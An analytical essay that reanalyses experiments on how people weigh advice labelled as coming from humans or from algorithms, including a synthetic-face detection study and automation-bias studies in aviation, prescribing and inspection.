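|---|---|---|
| Participant agrees with guidance | Hit | False alarm |
| Participant disagrees with guidance | Miss | Correct rejection |

With these definitions, a negative *c* means a lean towards agreeing with the guidance, not towards answering "real". The guidance says "real" for half the faces in each column, so someone who calls every face real has a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 50 per cent, and a *c* of zero. Someone who always follows the guidance has a strongly negative *c*, although she says "real" only half the time.

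The reported numbers fit the printed definitions. The agreement rates are 30.3 out of 40, or about .76, and 17.3 out of 40, or about .43. Putting these into the formulas as *H* and *F*, and doing the same for each group, gives the following:

| | *d′* in the paper | *d′* from agreement rates | *c* in the paper | *c* from agreement rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI guidance | 0.87 | 0.85 | −0.32 | −0.29 |
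| Human guidance | 0.94 | 0.90 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| Everyone | 0.90 | 0.87 | −0.28 | −0.26 |

Small gaps like these are expected when using group averages. Pearson and colleagues calculated the measures for each person and averaged them, which gives slightly larger values when people vary. A rough correction for this brings the figures for everyone to about 0.92 and −0.28.

The match in *d′* is weak evidence, because both ways of counting depend on the same overall accuracy. The match in *c* is stronger evidence, because if *c* measured a lean towards "real", it would be quite a coincidence for it to equal the lean towards the guidance and to be larger in the AI group by the same amount.

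Other details in the paper also favour this interpretation. People who said they never used the guidance had a higher *c* than those who always used it. This is to be expected if *c* measures agreement with the guidance, but odd if it measures a lean towards "real", because the cards said "real" for only half the faces and following them wouldn't push anyone in that direction. Earlier viewers had also been about equally accurate on the real and synthetic faces in the selection, so they had no noticeable lean. But a *c* of −0.28 in the usual sense would mean that the new participants got about 77 per cent of the real faces right and only 57 per cent of the synthetic ones.

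The software the researchers used doesn't show how they counted responses. They used the psycho package for R (Makowski, 2018). Its function takes the numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, as R Documentation's *Dprime (d') and Other Signal Detection Theory indices* explains, and it accepts whatever the user counts under those names. The code may still have counted in the usual way, and the article may describe it wrongly. The study's data and code are public, and counting how often participants answered "real" would show whether that is what happened.

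If the printed definitions are correct, the paper has evidence of a clear lean towards guidance that was no better than chance, not of a bias towards "real". That lean is more relevant to automation, but it was similar under both labels, so it is a tendency to follow advice and not specifically automation bias. The finding that *c* did not differ between the groups would also not be a separate result, since *c* would measure much the same thing as agreement.

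People who trusted others more readily had a slightly lower *c* (*b* = −0.05, *p* = .03). Pearson and colleagues took this to mean that trusting people call more faces real, which they found hard to reconcile with strategic use of the guidance. The result is easier to explain on the other reading, in which trusting people followed the guidance a bit more.

### Attitudes to AI

The result that Lancaster University emphasised comes from the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale, a questionnaire in which people rate 20 statements from 1 to 5. Some statements are favourable, such as "Artificially intelligent systems can help people feel happier", and some are hostile, such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister". Each kind has its own score, and ratings of the hostile statements are reversed so that a higher score always means a more positive attitude.

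Participants who more strongly rejected the hostile statements about AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Across the whole sample, *d′* was 0.15 lower for each extra point on this score (*p* = .004). In the AI group alone, it was 0.19 lower (*p* = .008), or about three more mistakes in 80 faces. The slope in the human group was not significant. Rejecting criticisms of AI is not quite the same as being enthusiastic about it, and the score for the favourable statements had no detectable effect.

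Pearson and colleagues infer that AI guidance "may be uniquely placed to engender biases in humans". That would require the slope for attitude to differ between the AI and human groups. A significant result in only one group doesn't establish this, because two nearly equal slopes can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. The proper test is an interaction between attitude and source, which the main text doesn't report. One of its regressions includes the source of the guidance, but only as a separate predictor, which leaves the slope the same for both groups.

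The published slopes are −0.15 for the whole sample and −0.19 for the AI group, so the slope for the human group should be about −0.10. The difference between the groups is about 0.09, with a standard error of about 0.10 (*p* around .4). This estimate is rough because it treats the whole-sample slope as a weighted average of the two groups' slopes, which is only approximately true, but the difference isn't close to significant. The evidence that attitudes matter more with AI guidance than with human guidance is therefore weak.

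The evidence that attitudes to AI matter at all is better, but it's hard to say why they do. If *c* measures agreement with the guidance, the results are hard to reconcile with the obvious explanation that people who think well of AI copy it more and so pick up more of its mistakes. In the copying model, a person would have to go from copying 19 per cent of the cards to about 45 per cent for her *d′* to fall by 0.19, and her *c* would then fall by nearly 0.4. Even if this happened only in the AI group, the slope for *c* in the whole sample would be around −0.2, several times the slope that was significant for trust in humans. Yet Pearson and colleagues found no significant effect of attitudes to AI on *c*.

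Participants filled in the attitude scale after they had judged the faces, so their performance may have shaped their attitudes to AI, which would produce the same slope in the AI group. Someone who was good at the task would have repeatedly seen the algorithm's answers differ from her own on faces she was sure about, and might have ended up with a lower opinion of AI, while someone who was bad at it would have had less reason to object. Asking about attitudes a week before the task would rule this out.

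The scale also doesn't measure the technological protection fallacy. A person can find AI sinister and still think a face classifier has no prejudices, or like AI while knowing that it can pick up its makers' biases. Whether liking AI is harmful must also depend on how accurate the guidance is. When guidance is right half the time, almost any reliance on it lowers the accuracy of someone who beats chance. But in face-matching experiments with a much more accurate aid, people who trusted the aid more tended to do better.

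### How much the null result rules out

The groups agreed with their guidance at similar rates, but the experiment wasn't precise enough to show that the rates were the same. The AI group agreed with its guidance on 1.5 more faces on average, with a rough 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the paper's standard errors, of 0.4 fewer to 3.4 more. In the copying model, people copied about 21 per cent of the AI cards and 17 per cent of the human ones, and the true difference could be as large as eight or nine percentage points. These results rule out a large preference for AI guidance in this task, but not a modest one.

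A few people may also have relied heavily on AI without this showing in the averages. The test that gave *p* = .37 compares ranks, so the size of the most extreme scores has little effect on it. The AI group had a larger standard error than the human group (0.76 against 0.59), which suggests that its members varied more. A few people who deferred to the algorithm almost every time would fit that pattern, and the public data would show whether there were any.

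The human and AI labels also differed in the number of sources and their expertise. The human cards referred to a hundred experts, while the AI cards referred to one algorithm. Many people would sensibly give a hundred experts more weight than one, so a preference for machines and a preference for large groups could have cancelled each other out. But the algorithm had supposedly been trained on this exact task, while the experts were skilled in recognising faces. A single human expert would have been a closer comparison.

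People can also notice when guidance is poor. A person who disagrees with an adviser on nearly half the faces may well decide that the adviser is useless, whether it is a human or an algorithm. Any special trust in the algorithm could have faded after the first ten or twenty faces and had little effect on the average over 80. Nightingale and colleagues recognized this limit in 2024 and called for work with more accurate guidance, which people would consider more trustworthy. *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2022) had already reported an experiment in which more than 1,560 people doing a similar task received advice from real detection software.

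The experiment had no concurrent control group that judged the 80 faces without guidance. Comparing the labels doesn't require one, but determining whether guidance helped or hurt does. Pearson and colleagues found that accuracy with guidance (66 per cent) did not differ significantly from their 67 per cent baseline. If people would have scored 70 per cent without guidance, the guidance lowered their accuracy by about four percentage points.

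Participants also had little reason to try hard, since they earned £5 regardless of how well they did. Copying a card to save effort was therefore reasonable. The flat payment applied to both groups, so it doesn't explain why they behaved alike, but people might treat machines and experts differently when more is at stake.

The study can't show whether anyone checked less because the guidance came from a machine, since it reports no measure of how long people looked at each face or what they looked at. The procedure also probably kept participants vigilant. They knew that some faces were attention checks, had seen the kinds of flaw to look for, and would be excluded if they missed too many. Real users of AI tools rarely get a warning that someone has planted mistakes for them to find.

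## Other experiments that label the same advice human or machine

Pearson and colleagues' null result comes from a single task in which the guidance was no better than chance. Other researchers have put human and machine labels on the same advice about faces, body weights, song charts, crowds and teachers. People matching faces followed a computer about as much as a person, but people estimating numbers usually gave more weight to an algorithm. Which adviser people favor seems to depend mostly on which one they think is better at the task, rather than which one they think is less biased.

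### Matching faces

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 paid volunteers in Maryland to judge whether each of 12 pairs of similar faces showed one person or two. Some volunteers saw only the faces. The others also saw a decision beside each pair, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers said had come from either a human or a computer. The researchers had actually assigned the decisions themselves, showing each pair with "same" to half of these volunteers and with "different" to the other half. Two extra pairs showed celebrities, and the researchers dropped the 33 people who got those wrong, leaving 343.

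The volunteers answered on a seven-point scale, from absolute certainty that the people were different to absolute certainty that they were the same. Seeing "same" instead of "different" moved the average answer by 0.39 of a point. The paper's summary calls the shift a full step on the scale, but that applies only around the uncertain middle. The decisions had almost the same influence under both labels:

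| | Computer | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Extra true matches accepted after "same" rather than "different" | 5.8 points | 5.2 points |
| Extra false matches accepted after "same" rather than "different" | 8.7 points | 8.3 points |
| Volunteers who trusted this source to identify a person | 56% | 53% |
| Volunteers who did not | 8% | 18% |

In the trust survey, more than twice as many people distrusted the human source as distrusted the machine, but the group given human decisions followed them just as much as the group given machine decisions.

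The experiment could still have missed a fairly large difference between the effects of the two labels. A rough calculation from the published test statistics puts the margin of error on that difference at about six percentage points either way. Each label moved people by only about seven points, so the computer could have had almost twice the influence of the human.

Howard and colleagues also concluded that the decisions did not draw attention away from the faces. Discriminability (*d′*) was about the same with and without them, and only the criterion moved. This would be important evidence about vigilance, but it is weaker than it looks. Without any decision to read, people accepted 70 per cent of the true matches and 19 per cent of the false ones. Suppose they had copied 7 per cent of the decisions without looking at the faces at all, and judged the rest as before:

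| | Copying model | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| True matches accepted after "same" | 72% | 72% |
| False matches accepted after "same" | 25% | 25% |
| True matches accepted after "different" | 65% | 66% |
| False matches accepted after "different" | 18% | 17% |

This model fits very closely, and under it *d′* would fall only from 1.40 to about 1.3, a drop within the study's margin of error. The results therefore don't show whether people studied every pair and leaned slightly towards the decision or skipped one pair in fourteen.

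The same laboratory repeated the task during the pandemic, with a digital mask over one face in each pair. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that the shift in people's criterion between the computer's "same" and "different" decisions more than doubled with masks, from 0.21 to 0.45. Most of the change was in false matches. Without masks, the false match rate was 21 per cent when the computer's decision was "same" and 16 per cent when it was "different". With masks, the rates were 33 and 13 per cent.

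People were less accurate with the masks but just as confident, averaging 1.88 both with and without them on a scale from 0 ("not sure") to 3 ("absolutely certain"). They relied more on the computer, apparently without noticing. Each group had only about 50 people, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

In a second study of 497 people, those who saw masked faces were told that the algorithm was right either 65 or 95 per cent of the time. The shifts were smaller, at 0.16 and 0.25 respectively. Even a claim of 95 per cent accuracy seems to have reduced the computer's influence compared with no claim at all, although this comparison is between two separate studies. Barragan and colleagues suggest that people had assumed by default that the algorithm was highly accurate. However, nobody in either study saw the decisions credited to a human, so people might rely just as heavily on a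 colleague when the faces are hard to see.

### Estimating numbers

People do sometimes respond to the machine label itself. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, had people make an estimate, read some advice and then estimate again. They measured how far each person moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 140 pounds, reads the advice "163 pounds" and changes her answer to 150, she has moved 10 of the 23 pounds toward the advice, a weight of 0.43. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, and adopting it gives 1.

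Everyone in an experiment received the same numbers, which were averages of earlier participants' guesses. The researchers could truthfully credit these numbers either to people or to an algorithm, because people made the guesses and averaging is a simple algorithm.

| Task | Participants | Weight on "algorithm" | Weight on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
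| Chart positions of pop songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Whether a stranger would like a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The photograph task is the best evidence in this literature for an effect of the machine label alone. One group read that the advice was the average estimate of participants in a past experiment. The other read that an algorithm had run calculations on estimates from participants in a past study. These descriptions are nearly equivalent, but the second group gave the advice 50% more weight. Some people in that group may have assumed that the algorithm did something more sophisticated than averaging.

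Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list for specialists in judgement and decision making, to predict the result of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give the human advice 0.14 more weight, but people gave it 0.12 less. Pearson and colleagues made the opposite mistake seven years later, when they expected deference to AI and didn't find it.

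These results don't show over-reliance, because the advice was good and the machine label reduced people's general reluctance to take advice. In the photograph task, the advice was one pound off the true weight, so people would have done better to follow it almost completely, but even those with the algorithm label moved less than halfway toward it. In another experiment, the algorithm drew on 314 people's estimates, while the human adviser was one person picked at random from the same 314, so the algorithm's advice deserved far more weight. People gave it a weight of 0.34, against 0.24 for the person's advice.

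People rely more on both kinds of adviser when the task is harder. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, ran three experiments in which a total of 1,500 people estimated the number of people in photographs of crowds. The advice came either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first experiment, the advice was always the correct number. People gave the algorithm's advice about 0.11 more weight overall. When the photograph was hard rather than easy, they gave about 0.13 more weight to the other people's average guess and about 0.17 more to the algorithm's advice.

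So most of the effect of difficulty appeared whether the advice was labeled human or machine. The extra effect for algorithms was small but consistent, between 0.035 and 0.038 in all three experiments. In the second, where each person saw both labels, the algorithm had a reliable advantage only on hard photographs. Bogert and colleagues note that earlier studies had found no effect of difficulty on the preference for algorithms, or the reverse effect, so the result may depend on the task. If it does extend to fingerprints, examiners will rely most on the computer for smudged prints, where their own checks are least likely to reveal its mistakes.

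The first crowd experiment also found a small sign that people relax when the advice comes from an algorithm. The two groups took about the same time over their initial guess on the first photograph, before any advice. Across the whole task, people who were getting the algorithm's advice spent slightly less time on their initial guesses and felt surer of them. The difference in time was barely significant (*p* = .045), and the researchers did not set out to test it. But few label experiments report a measure of effort under two labels with identical advice, which is needed to test the prediction about vigilance.

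### After a visible mistake

People can quickly lose faith in a machine. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to forecast how well business students had done after admission, and to choose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. Some first watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the correct answer after each one. These people were less likely to choose the model, and in the first study their confidence in it was about 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.0 among people who had seen no forecasts. Seeing their own errors didn't significantly lower participants' confidence in themselves.

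The pattern held in a second task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers, where the model's errors were about half the size of people's. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model and a human perform, and 610 of them saw the model do better. People who had seen both were still less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it perform.

It was reasonable to lose some confidence in the model, particularly for anyone who had expected a sophisticated model to be nearly always right. The model for business students was typically off by more than 20 percentiles, and in the first study it would have earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10. But switching to the human forecasts was a mistake, because they would have earned $1.38.

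In this study the model and the humans gave different forecasts and people chose between them, so it was not a label experiment. Logg and colleagues point out that participants who had seen no forecasts chose the model at least as often as the human, although the study is often cited as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. When they reran the airline task without any feedback, 88 per cent of participants chose the model over another participant, and 66 per cent chose it over their own estimate. The instructions called it a sophisticated model "put together by thoughtful analysts", which probably made people more willing to choose it.

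The third crowd experiment by Bogert and colleagues still gave identical advice under both labels, but half of it was now twice the correct number. People gave this bad advice less weight than good advice, whichever source it came from, but the drop was larger for the algorithm (more than 0.14) than for the crowd (0.11). If the word "algorithm" made people stop checking, they should have been less sensitive to the quality of its advice, but they were slightly more sensitive. However, an answer of 200 for a photograph of 100 people is fairly easy to doubt, unlike a lookalike fingerprint.

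Initial deference and later rejection may both come from expecting too much of machines. Someone who thinks a computer is nearly infallible has good reason to follow it at first and to be shocked by its first mistake. If so, people would correct their trust, perhaps too far, wherever they find out the right answer. Fingerprint examiners often don't find out, so an examiner who accepts a wrong match that nobody challenges will remember the case as another success for the system.

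People can become warier without feedback, by comparing the machine's answers with their own. In the second mask study, 69 per cent of those with an algorithm trusted it beforehand. Afterwards, 53 per cent of those with the "95 per cent" algorithm trusted it, as did 45 per cent of those with the "65 per cent" one. But trust also fell from 77 to 68 per cent in the control group, which had no algorithm, so some of the drop may reflect the difficulty of the task. Comparing answers is also an unreliable test for people who are bad at the task, because they may mark the machine down when it is right and they are wrong.

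### Who the human adviser is

The label "human" can refer to a random member of the public or a leading specialist, and people have good reason to treat their advice differently. In the experiments where people favoured the algorithm, the human advisers were ordinary participants.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) told participants that a prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants took the role of public officials judging teachers. The prediction of each teacher's performance conflicted with other evidence about that teacher, which made the experiment a direct test of automation bias. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, and a second experiment gave the same result.

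| Experiment | Machine adviser | Human adviser | Followed more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logg and colleagues, songs | An algorithm | 275 other participants | Algorithm |
| Bogert and colleagues, crowds | An algorithm trained on 5,000 images | 5,000 other people | Algorithm |
| Howard and colleagues, face pairs | A computer | A human | Neither |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, teachers | An algorithm | A human expert | Neither |
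| Pearson and colleagues, synthetic faces | An algorithm trained for the task | 100 people with expertise in face recognition | Neither |

Expertise explains most of the results in the table, but not those for the face pairs, where the human had no stated skill. Perceived competence explains those too. About as many volunteers trusted a computer to identify a person as trusted a human to do it, and they followed the two equally. In the airline task, people rated their confidence in the model at 3.8 out of 5 and in another participant at 2.5, and nearly all of them chose the model. However, the five experiments differ in many other ways, so they provide only weak support for perceived competence as the explanation.

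A much larger body of research gives it some support. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of earlier studies. According to MIT Sloan, it covers more than 160 studies and over 80,000 participants. In MIT's *How we really judge AI*, Jackson Lu, one of the paper's authors, explains that people prefer AI when they see it as more capable than a human and see no need for a personalised approach, and otherwise prefer the human. Coders, not the original participants, rated how capable the AI would seem and how personal each task was, so the analysis links participants' preferences to other people's impressions of the tasks.

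The condition about personal treatment fits some studies better than others. Logg and colleagues cite earlier work in which people imagining themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation of surgery more often than a computer's. Yet their own participants preferred an algorithm for predicting romantic attraction, which is also a personal subject. Those participants, however, were predicting someone else's taste, and they would not be going on the date themselves. People may object when a machine treats them as a number but not when it treats someone else that way.

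Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people in a second meta-analysis and found a small average preference for humans (a standardised difference of −0.21). They concluded that consumers' resistance to AI depends strongly on context, is changing rapidly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Neither meta-analysis can settle whether people over-rely on machine advice, because both averages include other things. The second average counts a shopper's dislike of an AI stylist, and the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* shows that the first combined attitudes with behaviour and software with physical robots.

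The weight given to advice also depends on who receives it. Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 301 members of the public and 70 national security professionals, most of whom worked for the US government. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from human forecasters. The professionals gave little weight to either, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. This is some reason to doubt that forensic examiners will trust a computer too much. But the professionals were reading one-off advice from an unfamiliar source, while an examiner uses the same search system every day and can't realistically work without it.

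### What it means if the label makes no difference

People may defer too much to a machine even if they would defer just as much to a person. In the face-matching experiment, volunteers accepted 25 per cent of the false matches after seeing a "same" decision, compared with 19 per cent when they saw no decision, and it didn't matter whether the decision was labelled as human or machine. The volunteers relied too much on the advice, but a mistaken belief about technology isn't needed to explain their errors.

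If examiners trusted computers in particular, a laboratory might help by teaching them that software can be biased, or by replacing the computer's verdict with a colleague's. If they lean on any verdict they see, a colleague's would mislead them just as much. Howard and colleagues mention an arrangement that would address both problems, in which the examiner decides without seeing the algorithm's answer and a third party combines the two.

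People who give human and machine advice equal weight will still be swayed more often once machines are introduced, because they will get more advice. Few laboratories could have a colleague offer an opinion on every print before the examiner looks at it, but a computer can rank candidates for all of them.

The label may also affect some reasons for following advice more than others. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* separates informational influence, where people follow others to be right, from normative influence, where they follow others to go along with the group. Humans and AI had the same informational influence in both of its studies. Human advice swayed people more overall when the advisers were equally reliable, but not when their accuracy varied. An examiner may find it easier to disagree with a computer than with a colleague, who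 will have to be told about the disagreement. If so, human advice would be the greater danger in some laboratories.

Dror's original point about bias can hold even when the label has no effect. In their second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more willing to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the human expert. So an ethnically unbiased prediction could still lead to biased decisions, because people choose when to believe it. It would therefore be a mistake to think the algorithm guaranteed a fair outcome, even though participants did not trust it more than the human expert.

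In most of these experiments, the machine was little more than a label, such as "an algorithm", attached to a number or verdict given without reasons. A language model can explain its answer fluently and reply when the user objects. An experiment could show everyone the same explanation and credit it to either a model or a person, which would isolate the effect of the label but remove any difference in how the two normally write. Pearson and colleagues suggest that people over-rely on language models because the models' answers sound sure. If so, the advice labelled human in such an experiment would sound just as sure, and the experiment would find no difference between the labels.

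## Experiments with and without an automated check

Most of the label experiments gave everyone advice, and few measured how carefully people looked. Other experiments compared people working with and without an automated aid. The aid helped people a lot when it was right, but those who had it missed far more of the problems it failed to flag than those who worked without it. There is good evidence from experiments on prescribing medicines that people with the aid also looked less, but the evidence from other tasks is weaker.

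### A simulated cockpit

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people flying a simple simulator with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, evidently describes the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press one button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and another whenever a gauge went into its red zone, where it stayed for ten seconds unless the student responded.

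There were 100 of these map and gauge events. Half the students had a scripted aid that announced events and said which button to press. It was right about 88 events, gave no prompt for six and gave the wrong instruction for the other six. The researchers told these students that the gauges and map were completely reliable but the aid was not.

| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 with no prompt | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
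| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | None given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses overall, of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Both groups faced the same six events, so the difference between 41 and 3 per cent is strong evidence that the aid caused omission errors. The 65 per cent has no such comparison, because the group without the aid received no wrong instructions to follow.

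Students still did better overall with the aid. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, people without it did better on a monitoring task, but this probably refers to the events where the aid failed. If students had kept responding at the same rates, the aid would have had to fail on about a fifth of events before they were better off without it.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that Skitka and colleagues asked whether such aids make people less vigilant and wrote, "Put simply, the answer is yes." They had counted missed events but had not measured where people looked. However, a gauge in its red zone is hard to misjudge, so a student who left one there for ten seconds probably hadn't looked at it or had barely noticed what it showed.

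It isn't clear how the students with the aid used the attention it spared them. They were no better than the other students at tracking the target, the task that needed the most constant attention, and both groups rated their effort the same.

They also underestimated the aid on average, thinking it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Those who made more errors agreed more strongly that the aid let them offload responsibility (a correlation of .44 for omission errors and .66 for commission errors) and that it made their responses more accurate (.44 and .59). Students who thought the aid often gave wrong instructions made fewer errors, although one passage in Skitka's report mistakenly states the opposite.

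The students answered these questions afterwards, so some may have been explaining their own behaviour to themselves. The answers are also about accuracy and responsibility, not impartiality. A gauge monitor seems unlikely to protect anyone from human prejudice, so people can apparently become much less vigilant without holding the belief Dror describes.

Working in pairs didn't significantly improve performance either. Skitka had another 144 students do the task alone or in pairs, all with the aid, and they missed an average of 1.85 of the six unprompted events. However, the second student in each pair also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do.

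Professional pilots made similar mistakes in more realistic simulators. Aviation Today reports that nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, though they later said on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. That trial had no comparison group without the message. In a separate study, 75 per cent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of pilots using paper checklists.

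### Prescribing with good alerts, bad alerts and none

Hospital prescribing systems often warn doctors about dangerous prescriptions. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested what happens when the warnings are wrong, with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees.

Each student prescribed medicines for nine fictional patients on a simulated system. For each patient, the student read a short history and a list of medicines to enter. One medicine on every list was dangerous for that patient, and the student was supposed to notice and leave it out. The system included a standard drug reference with enough information for the student to recognise the danger.

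The researchers scripted the alerts in three ways:

- Correct alerts. A warning appeared when the student entered the dangerous medicine, and at no other time.
- Incorrect alerts. No warning appeared for the dangerous medicine, but one appeared for a safe medicine.
- No alerts. The students knew that the automatic check was off, and the researchers advised them to use the drug reference.

Every student had three patients under each arrangement. One patient had a list of three medicines, one had another list of three but the student was interrupted, and one had a list of eight. The interruption was a request to work out a dose, which appeared while the student was reading about a drug.

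Students were told beforehand that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the reference. In fact, the alerts were wrong for half of the patients with alerts.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prescribed the dangerous medicine** | | | |
| Short list | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| Short list, interrupted | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% |
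| Long list | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
| **Left out the safe medicine** | | | |
| Short list | 3.3% | 4.2% | 69.2% |
| Short list, interrupted | 6.0% | 1.0% | 59.5% |
| Long list | 12.5% | 10.0% | 64.2% |

According to the paper's summary, incorrect alerts increased omission errors by 33.3, 24.5 and 26.7 per cent. These are percentage points, the differences between the last column and the first. The summary's figures for commission errors, "65.8%", "53.5%" and "51.7%", are also differences from the first column, although the wording suggests they are the shares of students who followed the false alert. The actual shares were a little higher.

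Unaided students missed about half of the dangerous medicines, which left many errors for the alerts to prevent. Averaged over all patients, correct alerts reduced misses by 41 percentage points and incorrect ones increased them by 29. If students always reacted this way, a system that caught more than about 41 per cent of dangerous prescriptions would reduce the number they missed. This calculation does not count patients who would go without a medicine they needed because of a false alarm.

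The missing alert may not explain the entire rise in misses. With incorrect alerts, the system failed to flag the dangerous medicine and also flagged a safe one for the same patient. A student who had just dealt with that warning might have concluded that she had found the patient's problem and stopped looking. The correct alerts would have encouraged this habit, since they also came one per patient. A version with no alert for either medicine would show how much the false alarm mattered.

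Parasuraman and Manzey's review had linked complacency to situations in which several tasks compete for attention. The medical students had only one main task and no time limit, but they still made many more mistakes when the alerts were faulty. Neither the interruptions nor the longer lists detectably changed this effect. However, unaided students did about as badly with short lists as with long ones, so the long lists may not have been much harder.

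The students knew nobody would take the medicines, and many experienced doctors would have recognised the dangers from memory, so Lyell and colleagues warn against treating these figures as rates for real hospitals.

### How much of the rise comes from less checking

The prescribing system had logged every drug reference that students opened. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) used these logs to measure checking directly, excluding patient cases that involved interruptions.

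| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the reference for the dangerous medicine | 47% | 44% | 15% |
| Share of task time spent reading references | 34% | 18% | 27% |
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine | 47% | 8% | 77% |

The reading times cover only patients for whom the student opened at least one reference. The drop from 47 to 15 per cent is the most direct evidence in this group of experiments that an automated aid makes people check less.

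Some of that drop occurred because students shifted their checking to the medicines that alerts flagged and mostly neglected everything else. When the alert was correct, students opened the reference for the dangerous medicine almost as often as they did without alerts. When the alert was false, 49 per cent opened the reference for the safe medicine it had flagged.

They also spent a smaller share of their time reading, but this figure is harder to interpret. Dealing with an alert takes time, so the share would fall even if students read for as long. In the no-alert condition, students also received fresh advice to use the reference, which may have led them to read more. Students read least when the alerts were correct, which is also when they made the fewest mistakes.

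With incorrect alerts, students who didn't open the reference for the dangerous medicine missed the danger 83 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who did. Lyell and colleagues think it very likely that less checking caused errors. That is plausible, but the students chose what to open. Someone who already suspects a medicine has more reason to look it up, so the students who opened the reference would probably have done better even if it had been blank.

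The published counts allow a rough estimate of how much less checking could explain. Without alerts, 35.4 per cent of openers and 57.5 per cent of non-openers missed the danger. Suppose students had kept those rates but opened the reference only 15.4 per cent of the time, as they did with incorrect alerts:

0.154 × 35.4% + 0.846 × 57.5% = 54%

The actual figure was 77 per cent, up from 47. On this estimate, opening fewer references accounts for only 7 of the 30 points.

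That may be too low, because when there were no alerts, some students probably skipped the reference because they already knew the medicine was dangerous. The students who stopped opening it may have needed it more. If all of them would have missed the danger without it, the figure rises to about 68 per cent, still below 77.

The students also seem to have made less use of what they already knew. When they had no alerts, they caught 54 dangerous medicines without opening the relevant reference. With incorrect alerts, they caught only 35 this way, even though they left the reference unopened in more cases (203, up from 127). The drop from 54 to 35 is only about twice its standard error, so chance may account for some of it.

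Lyell and colleagues also discuss "looking but not seeing", in which people open the right information and still make the mistake. This happened, but the alerts may have had little to do with it. Among students who opened the drug reference, 46 per cent missed the danger when given incorrect alerts, and 35 per cent missed it without alerts. The first figure comes from only 37 students' checks, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Many students misread or misapplied the reference even with no computer check to distract them.

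In 2018 the same three researchers tested whether students missed dangers because they were mentally overloaded. Students who missed dangerous medicines reported lower cognitive load, or mental effort, than students who caught them. This fits the idea that they weren't thinking hard about medicines that triggered no alert. But catching a danger may itself have raised the load, because the student then had to look into it and decide what to do. Students who followed false alerts reported about the same load as those who didn't.

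The three papers support some steps from alerts to errors better than others. Every student worked both with and without alerts, in random order, so the experiment gives good evidence that faulty alerts made students check the dangerous medicine less and miss more errors. The evidence that checking less led to more misses is weaker, because it compares students who chose to check with students who didn't. Checking less very likely did lead to more misses, but the counts suggest that something else contributed too.

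### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

People can also look just as much and still find fewer errors. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to search 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred except inside a small square that followed the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a student had uncovered and for how long.

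One group inspected the boards alone. The other received boards that an industrial robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects it had found. The marks were correct for the first 72 defects, but five of the last 24 defects had no mark.

Cymek and colleagues expected students working after the robot to uncover less of each board and spend less time on it. Here are the results for each kind of measure:

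- Time. Both groups took their time over the boards.
- Looking. Both groups uncovered almost the whole of each board, and both rated their effort as high.
- Accuracy. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of the five unmarked defects, and students working alone found 4.2.

So people working after the robot missed about twice as many of these defects (34 per cent against 16), though they did not clearly search any less. Cymek and colleagues suggest that these participants kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it revealed. However, the researchers chose a sample only large enough to detect large differences between groups, so they could have missed a modest drop in the time spent searching or the area searched.

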